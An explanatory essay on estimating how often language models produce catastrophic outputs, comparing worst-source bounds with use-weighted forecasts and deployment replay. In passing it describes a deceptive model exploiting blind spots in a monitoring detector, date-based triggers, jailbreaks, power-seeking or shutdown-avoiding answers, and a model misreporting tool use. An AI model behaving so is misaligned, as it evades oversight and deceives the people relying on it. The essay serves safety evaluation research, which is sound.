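# Estimating the Risk of Catastrophic AI Outputs from the Worst of Several Prompt Sources

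## Why a catastrophe probability depends on the prompts assumed

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces another text in reply. Developers train it to do well on average, but it can still produce something disastrous on a few rare prompts. Researchers call the problem of estimating how likely this is low probability estimation, or tail risk estimation. The probability is undefined until somebody specifies which prompts the model will get. For example, a model that never gives dangerous advice to people who want recipes may occasionally give it to people who ask it to play a villain.

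### The formal problem

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem as follows. There is a model $M$, which maps inputs to outputs. There is an input distribution $D$, which gives every possible input a probability. And there is a yes-or-no test $C$, which returns 1 for the outputs one is worried about and 0 for all others. The quantity to estimate is

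$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

The catastrophe probability is the probability that $C$ returns 1 on the model's output when the prompt $x$ is drawn at random from $D$.

The notation treats $M$ as deterministic, so that the same prompt always leads to the same output, but chatbots usually pick each word partly at random. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, points out that this changes little in the theory, because one can count the random bits as part of the input. But the randomness matters to anyone who tests a model by asking each question only once. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, without trying to trick it. When the model always chose its most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they drew 10,000 random answers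 to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. So each prompt has its own probability of failure, often small but above zero, and the probability over $D$ is the average of these.

The test $C$ is the catastrophe detector. The term comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, which considers an AI engineering assistant that should never propose, for example, a doomsday device. In that paper, a catastrophic behaviour is one that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. The definition excludes some serious harms, like a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

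The estimate is useful only if $C$ has a reasonable chance of catching each real catastrophe and a useful model can be found that almost never triggers $C$. The Center says it doesn't know how to build such a detector. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model inspect each proposed action. The trusted model would have extra time, could question the stronger model, and could flag anything it didn't understand. If this detector catches only a small fraction of catastrophes, the estimate will be too low, but a malicious model would still tend to get a higher estimate than a benign one. A complete blind spot is worse, because a capable model could exploit it to act catastrophically and still get an estimate of zero. If the detector flags enough harmless outputs because they confuse it, benign models will look dangerous too.

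In the experiments so far, $C$ stands for something much less serious than a catastrophe. Angell and colleagues use a judge model that scores each answer between 0 and 1, and they count 0.75 or above as harmful. Wu and Hilton pick an arbitrary word fragment and count a "catastrophe" whenever the model ranks that fragment first. Neither paper measures a catastrophe rate in the strict sense, so their numbers are best read as evidence about how rare outputs behave and how well one can estimate their frequency.

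The formula places no restriction on $D$, so someone has to choose it. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes that $D$ can be any distribution that one can formally specify, including the output of another generative model.

### Why one in a million is a lot

A failure rate of one in a million messages is nearly safe for a person who asks a chatbot ten questions a day, but not for the developer, whose users together send far more. ChatGPT users sent over 2.5 billion messages a day in 2025, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that failure rate, there would be over 2,500 failures a day. The number of messages has probably grown since then. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit* reports a July 2026 claim by OpenAI's finance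 chief of more than a billion active users.

Angell and colleagues calculate that even a much smaller service, with a million queries a day and the same rate, would produce about one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%. Parulekar and Liu (2026) put it more strongly in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, writing that large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties".

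The volume of prompts is one reason to care about tiny probabilities, but Hilton gives distribution shift as the main one. Distribution shift means that the prompts a model receives in use differ from those in training or testing, and it can make a rare kind of prompt common. Users cause such a shift on purpose when they look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A failure that occurred once in a billion test prompts may then occur daily, even though the model hasn't changed.

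### Why testing on a sample doesn't settle it

A developer who runs a model on 10,000 prompts drawn from $D$ and sees no failures has learned almost nothing about whether the true failure rate is one in a million or one in a trillion. The probability of seeing no failures is about 99% at the first rate and 99.999999% at the second. Yet at 2.5 billion messages a day, the first rate means 2,500 failures a day and the second means one about every 400 days.

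Wu and Hilton give the general rule that counting works when the probability is larger than about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. Far below that, the count is almost always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. The brute-force remedy is to raise $n$. Wu and Hilton drew $2^{32}$ samples (about 4.3 billion) for each combination of model and input distribution to get reference values for outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. This was practical because their largest model had four layers. Parulekar and Liu call sampling in the same range computationally infeasible as a method of estimation. They add that underestimates hide real failures, while overestimates raise false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place.

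Some methods that improve on counting work fairly well. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a dangerous answer, fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. It forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, and 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

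But the forecast depends on the assumption that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that a test can miss a failure because deployment may involve far more queries than the test did, or because it may involve different ones. Their method addresses the difference in number, and they say they don't study what happens when the distributions differ.

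The choice of prompts may well change the answer more than anything else in the calculation. Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword 309 harmful requests, 25 times each, in the way that different users might phrase the same question. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, the model Phi-4 had an estimated harm probability of $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ on the original wording and $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ on the most harmful rewording, a factor of 300 million. The exact size of that gap isn't reliable, because it reflects the worst of 25 attempts and because the smaller figure is a statistical estimate. Nobody could observe an event that rare directly, so the estimate was built from the answers of a deliberately unsafe version of the model. But the rewordings with the highest estimates did yield harmful answers in fewer attempts when the researchers sampled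 the ordinary model, and many of the other requests also showed shifts of several orders of magnitude.

### Sources, weights and mixtures

Real traffic mixes different uses, so it helps to split $D$ into prompt sources, each a probability distribution over inputs. A source might be the traffic of one product, or a set of prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona. A red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults, is also a source. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the team as a process that produces inputs and asking how likely that process is to produce a catastrophic one. Jones and colleagues built another kind of source, 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's messages) that assigned the model different jobs and personalities, because each role could make misaligned actions more likely.

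Write $p_k$ for the failure rate of source $k$, the probability that a prompt drawn from that source leads to an output on which $C$ returns 1. Give each source a weight $w_k$, with the weights adding up to 1. A mixture is the distribution that first picks a source at random according to the weights and then draws a prompt from it. Its failure rate is the weighted average

$$p_{\text{mix}} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k.$$

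Take a model with three sources of traffic. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is typical.

| Source | Weight | Failure rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.90 | $10^{-7}$ | $0.90 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Coding agents | 0.099 | $10^{-6}$ | $0.99 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Role-play personas | 0.001 | $10^{-4}$ | $1.00 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Mixture | 1 | | $2.89 \times 10^{-7}$ |

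A million prompts drawn from this mixture would produce about 0.29 failures on average, with about a 25% chance of at least one. If all million came from the persona source, the expected number would be 100. Both figures accurately describe the same model, but they differ by a factor of about 346 because they assume different prompts. The persona source supplies one in a thousand of the mixture's prompts but slightly more than a third of its expected failures. A test of 10,000 prompts drawn from the mixture would contain only about ten persona prompts.

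The weights matter as much as the rates, and they're hard to estimate. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that programming makes up a relatively small share of ChatGPT use. United Nations University puts programming at 4.2% of messages and games and role-play at 0.4%. These categories don't match the three sources above well (a question about Python isn't a coding agent at work), but if we use them as weights anyway and count everything else as ordinary chat, the average rises from $2.89 \times 10^{-7}$ to about $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Most of the increase comes from the persona source, whose weight rises from 0.1% to 0.4%.

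A failure rate also doesn't show how the failures are spread within a source. The persona source's rate of $10^{-4}$ could mean that every persona prompt carries the same small risk, or that one in ten thousand contains a trigger that causes the failure every time. A trigger is an input, or a feature of inputs, on which an otherwise well-behaved model produces the catastrophic output. Anyone who finds the trigger can use it repeatedly, and the rate of $10^{-4}$ then has no bearing on how often the failure happens.

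Hilton's standard example of a trigger is a date. A model could check every input for signs of the current year, behaving normally while the year seems to be before 2032 and completely differently from then on. If no prompt from the three sources makes the year seem to be 2032 or later, the three failure rates in the table stay the same, and so does the failure rate of any mixture of the sources.

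### Which distribution should the number refer to?

The field is divided over which prompt distribution, or set of distributions, the reported probability should refer to, though everyone can accept the formula and the arithmetic.

One answer is to report the failure rate of the worst source on the list, here $10^{-4}$. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) applies the same worst-case standard when training a model. Another is to weight the sources by their expected use, which gives $2.89 \times 10^{-7}$ in the example and depends on a traffic forecast. A third, which the Alignment Research Center has pursued, is to estimate the failure rate on a single distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input that might occur in deployment.

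The Center itself raises a concern about all of these, that a deceptive model might expect a particular input its testers have never thought of or can't produce. In that case, any distribution the testers construct may fail to reveal what the model would do.

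## The case for reporting the worst source on a list

Anyone who reports an average failure rate has to choose a weight for each source, and the weights are a forecast of how people will use the model. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, question the usual weights for models trained on data on many people's phones. The standard method weights each phone by the amount of data it supplied, which depends on accidents such as whether the phone was online or charging. In their example, most of the data comes from expensive phones, and 70% of the owners of those phones are technical users. Most of the people the model will serve own other phones, and only 5% of the owners of those other phones are technical.

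A model's loss measures how badly it does. Mohri and colleagues construct a case in which the model with the lowest loss on the pooled data has a higher loss than another available model when each is tested on its least favourable mix of sources. The gap remains even with unlimited data of the same kind.

A chatbot developer has a similar problem, because each company that buys access to the model has its own mix of prompts. A company with a role-play app may send only persona prompts. New products also change the mix, and attackers use the kinds of prompts they find most likely to make the model fail. The developer can avoid forecasting the mix by reporting the highest failure rate among the sources on the list.

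### One number for every mixture

Let $p_{\max}$ be the largest of the $K$ failure rates on the list. Replacing every $p_k$ in a mixture's weighted average with $p_{\max}$ can't make the average smaller, so

$$\sum_k w_k\, p_k \;\le\; \sum_k w_k\, p_{\max} \;=\; p_{\max}.$$

The mixture that gives the worst source a weight of 1 reaches this limit exactly. If $\Delta_K$ stands for the set of all possible weightings, then

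$$\max_{w \in \Delta_K} \sum_k w_k\, p_k \;=\; \max_k\, p_k.$$

The result depends on the failure rate being linear in the weights. Moving 1% of the traffic from source $i$ to source $j$ changes the rate by $0.01\,(p_j - p_i)$, whatever the mix was before. A mix of sources therefore cannot have a higher failure rate than the worst source in it.

In the three-source example, $p_{\max}$ is the persona source's $10^{-4}$, about 346 times the average. If the developer launches a companion app and the traffic becomes 75% ordinary chat, 5% coding agents and 20% role-play, the average rises from $2.89 \times 10^{-7}$ to about $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$, roughly seventyfold, with no change in the model. The old average would then be far too low, but $10^{-4}$ would still be a valid upper limit.

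The expected number of failures over $n$ messages is also at most $n\,p_{\max}$, even if the mix of sources changes daily or an attacker chooses the source of each message after reading the earlier replies. The bound assumes that every prompt is a random draw from the chosen source, so the attacker can't choose the prompt itself.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, build group DRO on this fact. Their uncertainty set, the collection of input distributions over which they take the worst case, contains every mixture of the listed groups. Since the worst mixture is always a single group, the objective is

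$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{k}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\big[\ell(\theta; x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $D_k$ for source $k$ and $\ell$ for the loss. If the loss is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, the expectation is just $p_k$. Someone who only wants to report a number keeps $\theta$ fixed and computes the inner maximum, while training also searches for a better $\theta$.

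One of their image experiments shows how far average accuracy can exceed accuracy on the worst group. After ordinary training, a classifier got hair colour right in 94.8% of test photographs but in only 41.1% of those from its worst group. The smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

### Evidence from neighbouring research

No published paper seems to apply group DRO directly to the probability that a language model produces a catastrophic output, so the case for doing so rests on related work. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists uses of the method in language modelling, such as choosing the mix of training data and fitting models to the preferences of different groups of people, but none involves rare disasters.

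Other recent applications also deal with common events. *RobustDebias* (2026) groups sentences by whether they mention gender or religion, to reduce bias. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test on mathematics problems in which the success rate on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) is closer to a deployment decision. It assigns weights to existing system prompts, which improves worst-case answer quality across groups of questions and leaves the average nearly unchanged. These results suggest that worst-group methods work on language models, at least for quantities that a modest sample can measure, which include a success rate of 39.6% but not a failure rate of $10^{-7}$.

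Most research on rare outputs has estimated something other than the risk from the worst prompt source. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, and Angell and colleagues also make their estimates one prompt at a time.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) come closest to a worst-source study of rare behaviour in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They estimate how often a model produces an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) or gets stuck repeating itself. To get a well-defined prompt distribution, they draw random numbers and convert them into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate. Each surrogate gives a different distribution, so each is a separate prompt source.

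Changing the surrogate changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and neither surrogate consistently gave the higher estimate. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gave runaway answers to 54.5% of the prompts built from its own vocabulary and to about 0.9% of those built from the vocabulary of the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The order was reversed for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 1.9% on its own vocabulary and 9.0% on Qwen3-0.6B's. Testers who used only one kind of prompt would have understated the risk for one of these two models.

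Eshra and colleagues write that a well-aligned model should keep severe behaviour rare under every such distribution, which is the worst-source standard, though they don't call it that. But an overlong answer wastes computing power and isn't a catastrophe, and they warn that their probabilities don't estimate what happens in deployment. The study is good evidence that the choice of source matters a lot, but weaker evidence about which sources belong on a list.

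Averages over subjects also hide differences. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mean safety score of 73.2% across ten areas of risk, but no model was consistently among the best in all ten, and even the strongest had notable weaknesses.

### Limits on how far the weights can move

Most developers don't expect all of their traffic to turn into role-play, so the plain maximum may seem too pessimistic. Mohri and colleagues allow for this by taking the worst case over a chosen subset of weightings. Choosing the subset is difficult, and they note that a narrow one may leave the model doing badly on some sources that matter.

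Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, propose a subset that depends on the original weights. Their method, topic CVaR, treats a body of text as a mixture of topics. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, which is roughly the average loss over the worst part of a distribution. A topic with weight $w_k$ in the training data can have a weight of at most $w_k/\alpha$ in the worst case, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With failure rates in place of their language-modelling loss, the quantity to report is

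$$\max_{q \in \Delta_K}\ \sum_k q_k\, p_k \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad q_k \le \frac{w_k}{\alpha} \ \text{ for every } k.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, no source can grow to more than ten times its original share. The maximum is easy to find. One gives the worst source as much weight as its cap allows, then does the same for the next worst, and continues until the weights add up to 1. In the example the persona source reaches its cap at 0.01. Coding agents have a cap of 0.99, which uses up everything that is left, so ordinary chat gets nothing:

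$$0.01 \times 10^{-4} + 0.99 \times 10^{-6} = 1.99 \times 10^{-6}.$$

This is about seven times the average and a fiftieth of the unrestricted worst case. Smaller values of $\alpha$ move the answer towards the worst source.

| $\alpha$ | Role-play personas | Coding agents | Ordinary chat | Worst-case failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.90 | $2.89 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | $1.99 \times 10^{-6}$ |
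| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | $1.09 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $1.00 \times 10^{-4}$ |

With the cap, the developer again has to make a forecast, but only of how fast shares can grow, which is less demanding than predicting each source's share. The companion app would far exceed the tenfold limit, because role-play would go from 0.1% of the traffic to 20%. The true failure rate would then be about ten times the reported $1.99 \times 10^{-6}$. Small sources are the most likely to cause this error, since one product launch can multiply their share many times over.

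Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, describe a restriction that doesn't use traffic shares at all. If every source has the same cap of $1/k$, the worst case is the average of the $k$ highest failure rates. For the two worst sources in the example, that is

$$\frac{10^{-4} + 10^{-6}}{2} = 5.05 \times 10^{-5}.$$

More generally, one can sort the failure rates from highest to lowest and take a weighted average with weights that never increase down the list. With three sources, weights of $(1, 0, 0)$ give the worst source's rate, and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ give the average of the worst two. Soma and colleagues want this flexibility because a few outlier groups can make the plain maximum useless, especially when an algorithm has generated the groups.

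Averaging the $k$ worst catastrophe rates helps little when the rates differ by factors of a hundred, because the average is then barely above $p_{\max}/k$, its lowest possible value. Such gaps may be common. In *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024) study problems where a few groups carry much more risk than the rest, and argue that large gaps between groups are normal in practice. The average is more useful when several sources have similar rates and the top one may lead only by sampling luck.

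*Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling* mentions another remedy for outliers, which is to discard a fraction of the examples with the highest loss. That would be a mistake here, because when the loss is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the highest-loss examples are the catastrophes.

### Why the groups have to mean something

An evaluator could ignore sources and take the worst case over every subset of prompts above a certain size. Oren and colleagues tried an equivalent method for language modelling, which they call sentence CVaR, and found it far too conservative. They explain the problem with a toy collection of six sentences, two from restaurant reviews and four from news, one of which is ungrammatical and very rare. A model that has to do equally well on every subset ends up giving all six the same probability, including the ungrammatical one. In real text, the worst subset can consist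 entirely of garbled sentences unlike anything the model will need to handle. Oren and colleagues therefore required each subset to be a mixture of whole topics.

Catastrophe rates make the objection stronger, because the loss can only be 0 or 1. Imagine an adversary who may pick any subset that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the traffic. The adversary takes the failing prompts first and fills the remaining space with harmless ones. If the overall failure rate is $p$, the failure rate in the worst subset is

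$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{p}{\alpha}\right).$$

For the example's average of $2.89 \times 10^{-7}$, this gives $2.89 \times 10^{-6}$ at $\alpha = 0.1$, and 1 once $\alpha$ is as small as the average. For a given $\alpha$, the result depends only on the average, so two models with the same average would get the same score even if one failed only in role-play and the other failed equally often everywhere. Using sources adds information because the adversary has to take all of a source's prompts, including the harmless ones.

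Oren and colleagues make a second correction in topic CVaR. Because some topics are inherently harder to predict than others, they measure the loss on each topic against a baseline for that topic. Catastrophe rates don't need this correction because the target is zero for every source.

### Groups that overlap

The proof holds even if the sources overlap. A list can include prompts with a villain persona, prompts in Welsh, prompts that give the model access to tools, and every combination of these. With 20 personas, 10 languages and tool access on or off, there are 400 combinations. If the failure rate is below some limit on each of the 400, it is also below that limit for each persona, language and tool setting, because the traffic for any one of them is a mixture of combinations.

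The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose that 1% of prompts have a villain persona, 1% are in Welsh and 1% give tool access, each independently of the others. The model fails on one in a hundred prompts that have all three features and never fails otherwise. Among the villain prompts, only one in 10,000 is also in Welsh with tool access, so the failure rate for villain prompts is

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6}.$$

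The rates for Welsh and for tool access are the same. Testing the three features separately would give a failure rate of one in a million for each, while the combination fails 10,000 times as often. Testing pairs of features helps only partly, since each pair has a failure rate of $10^{-4}$. Testers could also miss the problem completely. If they write all of their villain prompts in English, they will measure a failure rate of zero for that persona.

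If a combination makes up a share $s$ of a larger group whose failure rate is $p$, the combination's own failure rate could be as high as $\min(p/s, 1)$. The group's rate therefore puts almost no limit on the rate of a rare combination.

For this reason, Sagawa and colleagues form their groups by crossing attributes. Blond men, for example, are a separate group only when hair colour is crossed with gender. There is little direct evidence for language models, but *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports weaknesses specific to combinations of a request's language and its framing in time. The drawback of crossing attributes is that the list grows multiplicatively, and each entry needs its own failure rate estimate.

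### What the guarantee requires

Let $D_{\text{use}}$ be the distribution of prompts the model actually receives. The guarantee says that if there are weights $w_k$ such that

$$D_{\text{use}} = \sum_k w_k\, D_k,$$

then the failure rate in use is at most $\max_k p_k$. Under topic CVaR, the weights must also respect the caps. The model and the catastrophe detector have to stay the same too, so a developer who retrains the model has to measure the rates again.

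In the equation, each source's share can change, but the distribution of prompts within each source stays fixed. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) states the same assumption for hidden categories of data.

This is a strong requirement, because small changes in wording can change the risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a confidence threshold to decide which questions a model should answer, aiming to keep a measure of risk below 0.10, and then changed only the prompt template. A formal academic phrasing left the risk at 0.078, but a template that asked for explicit reasoning steps raised it to 0.203. If a developer had listed the questions as a single source, the new template would have changed the source even though its name and subject matter stayed the same.

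A source's failure rate also rises if its few worst prompts become more common. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) covers 34 models under six deployment conditions and finds that the most dangerous errors came mainly from a few questions. All 34 models got the highest-risk question wrong. If people asked such questions twice as often, the source's failure rate could nearly double.

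*TPO* (2026), a method for training models on people's preferences between answers, gives some protection against these changes by allowing for shifts in the prompts within each group as well as in the group weights. A safety factor does something similar for a reported failure rate. If no prompt becomes more than $c$ times as likely within its source, no source's rate can rise more than $c$-fold, and the failure rate in use is at most $c \max_k p_k$. With $c = 10$, the example's bound becomes $10^{-3}$. But no value of $c$ covers a prompt that had zero probability in every source, because $c$ times zero is still zero.

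## The case for weighting sources by expected use

The worst source's failure rate is an upper limit, but a developer may also want to forecast how often the model will fail in use. Software engineers make such forecasts with an operational profile, a list of the ways people use a program and how often each occurs. John Musa set out the method in the early 1990s at AT&T Bell Laboratories. The profile of a telephone exchange might be 80% ordinary calls, 15% forwarded calls and 5% conference calls. Testers draw their test cases in the same proportions, so the failure rate in testing estimates the rate customers will experience.

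A language model's operational profile is its set of source weights, and the number to report is the weighted average $\sum_k w_k p_k$. Multiplying this average by the number of messages gives the expected number of failures. Unlike a telephone exchange, which has a fixed menu of operations, a chatbot lets users type anything, so nobody can list every use. Developers can instead sample recent conversations. A large enough sample contains each common kind of use in roughly its true proportion, including kinds that nobody has named.

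### What the maximum leaves out

The main objection to the worst-source figure is that it ignores exposure, the number of prompts each source supplies. Suppose a developer has to choose between two models. Model A is from the earlier example, and the numbers for model B are also invented.

| Source | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.90 | $10^{-7}$ | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
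| Coding agents | 0.099 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Role-play personas | 0.001 | $10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Worst source | | $10^{-4}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Weighted average | | $2.89 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Expected failures per million messages | | 0.29 | 36 |

Model B looks twice as safe by its worst source, but it would fail about 125 times as often on this traffic.

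A single extreme source can also determine the score regardless of the others. If the list includes a set of jailbreaks that work half the time on both models, both score 0.5, and they would still score 0.5 if the developer made ordinary chat a thousand times safer. Those jailbreaks may have little to do with what people type. Jones and colleagues point out that searching for prompts that cause a failure can turn up cases too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss real failures by looking at the wrong prompts.

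Finally, the maximum gives only an upper bound on the expected number of harms. At 2.5 billion messages a day, model A's average implies about 720 failures a day, while its maximum implies at most 250,000. This matters when a developer is deciding what to fix. A filter that removed every failure in ordinary chat would prevent about 225 failures a day but leave the maximum unchanged. A filter that halved the persona source's failure rate would prevent only 125 a day but would halve the maximum.

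### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Evaluators still have to measure a weighted average, even when a test contains no failures. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues rely on measuring how close each query came to producing a failure. A query's elicitation probability, $e(x)$, is the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers query $x$. This probability can be small but measurable for a query that got a safe answer in the test.

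They use these probabilities to define three measures of risk over $n$ queries in deployment. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the $n$ queries. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - e(x_i)\big).$$

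The three measures can differ a lot. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of $10^{-5}$, the worst-query risk is $10^{-5}$ and no query passes the threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Aggregate risk is the closest of the three to the use-weighted view, because each query counts as often as people send it. The worst-query risk matters more if somebody can find the most dangerous query and send it repeatedly.

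All three depend mainly on the riskiest queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough value for $Q(1{,}000)$ but not for $Q(100{,}000)$, so the researchers extrapolate. They convert each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\log\big(-\log e(x)\big),$$

which rises as the query gets riskier. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls along a straight line:

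$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share equal to $1/n$ and converting the score back into a probability gives

$$-\log Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, the right-hand side shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose that $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by two thirds. The next two increases bring it to 2.67 and 1.78, so the forecast is about 0.002 at 10,000 queries and 0.017 at 100,000.

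To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its usual safeguards write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They gave these queries to four Claude models. In most experiments they measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because they could calculate this from the model's word probabilities without sampling answers. They compared their forecasts with a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries instead of the riskiest ones.

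| Measure | Gumbel-tail forecast | Log-normal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency from 1,000 queries, average error in powers of ten | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 queries, average error in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and the Gumbel-tail method made fewer than half as many. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. (The 86% given earlier is for a narrower setting, while the 72% includes tests with as few as 100 queries.) But if the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

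The method was less accurate in the cases where a developer would need it most. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's average error in estimating the highest probability of a misaligned answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. In cases where no system prompt in the test had pushed the model past 50%, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the method's advantage shrank from 0.07 to 0.04.

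The same curves can help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who wants the single most dangerous query the budget can buy, and who can generate attacks with Claude 3.5 Haiku or, at 10 to 100 times the cost per query, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, choosing by forecast gave the better generator 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the one that won more often. When the two generators' results differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was correct 79% of the time. In one example, Sonnet's queries were riskier when both models generated the same number, but ten times as many queries from Haiku still produced a more dangerous one. This supports the objection about exposure, because the weaker source became more dangerous through volume alone.

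The forecasts still depend on test and deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries are representative of future ones for many kinds of risk, and they suggest building test sets from earlier usage or small beta tests. They acknowledge that a beta test can't capture changes over time and that real attackers, unlike those in their experiments, may adapt to the model. The extrapolation also covered at most three orders of magnitude, far less than the gap between 1,000 test queries and billions of messages.

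### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested the use-weighted approach on its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool, and the share of bad replies becomes the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real traffic to see whether the forecast was right.

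OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production results, although it had improved the simulation after the model's release. The median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

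The study also compared the replayed conversations with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Like a worst-source bound, the set emphasizes difficult prompts, and OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that error rates on it don't represent average traffic. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by at least half after a release. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the Challenging Prompts in 7.

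Results on the Challenging Prompts can overstate how much a model has improved in production. For help with non-violent crimes, the failure rate on those prompts fell from 7.7% to zero between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the production rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. The replayed conversations gave a forecast of 12.0.

The evidence that replaying is more accurate than simply assuming no change is weaker. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were more accurate than the previous model's production rates in only 11 of 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues found no support for their hypothesis that replaying would be more accurate overall. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, replaying was more accurate in 8. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast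 was 1.7 per 100,000 and the true rate was 35.2.

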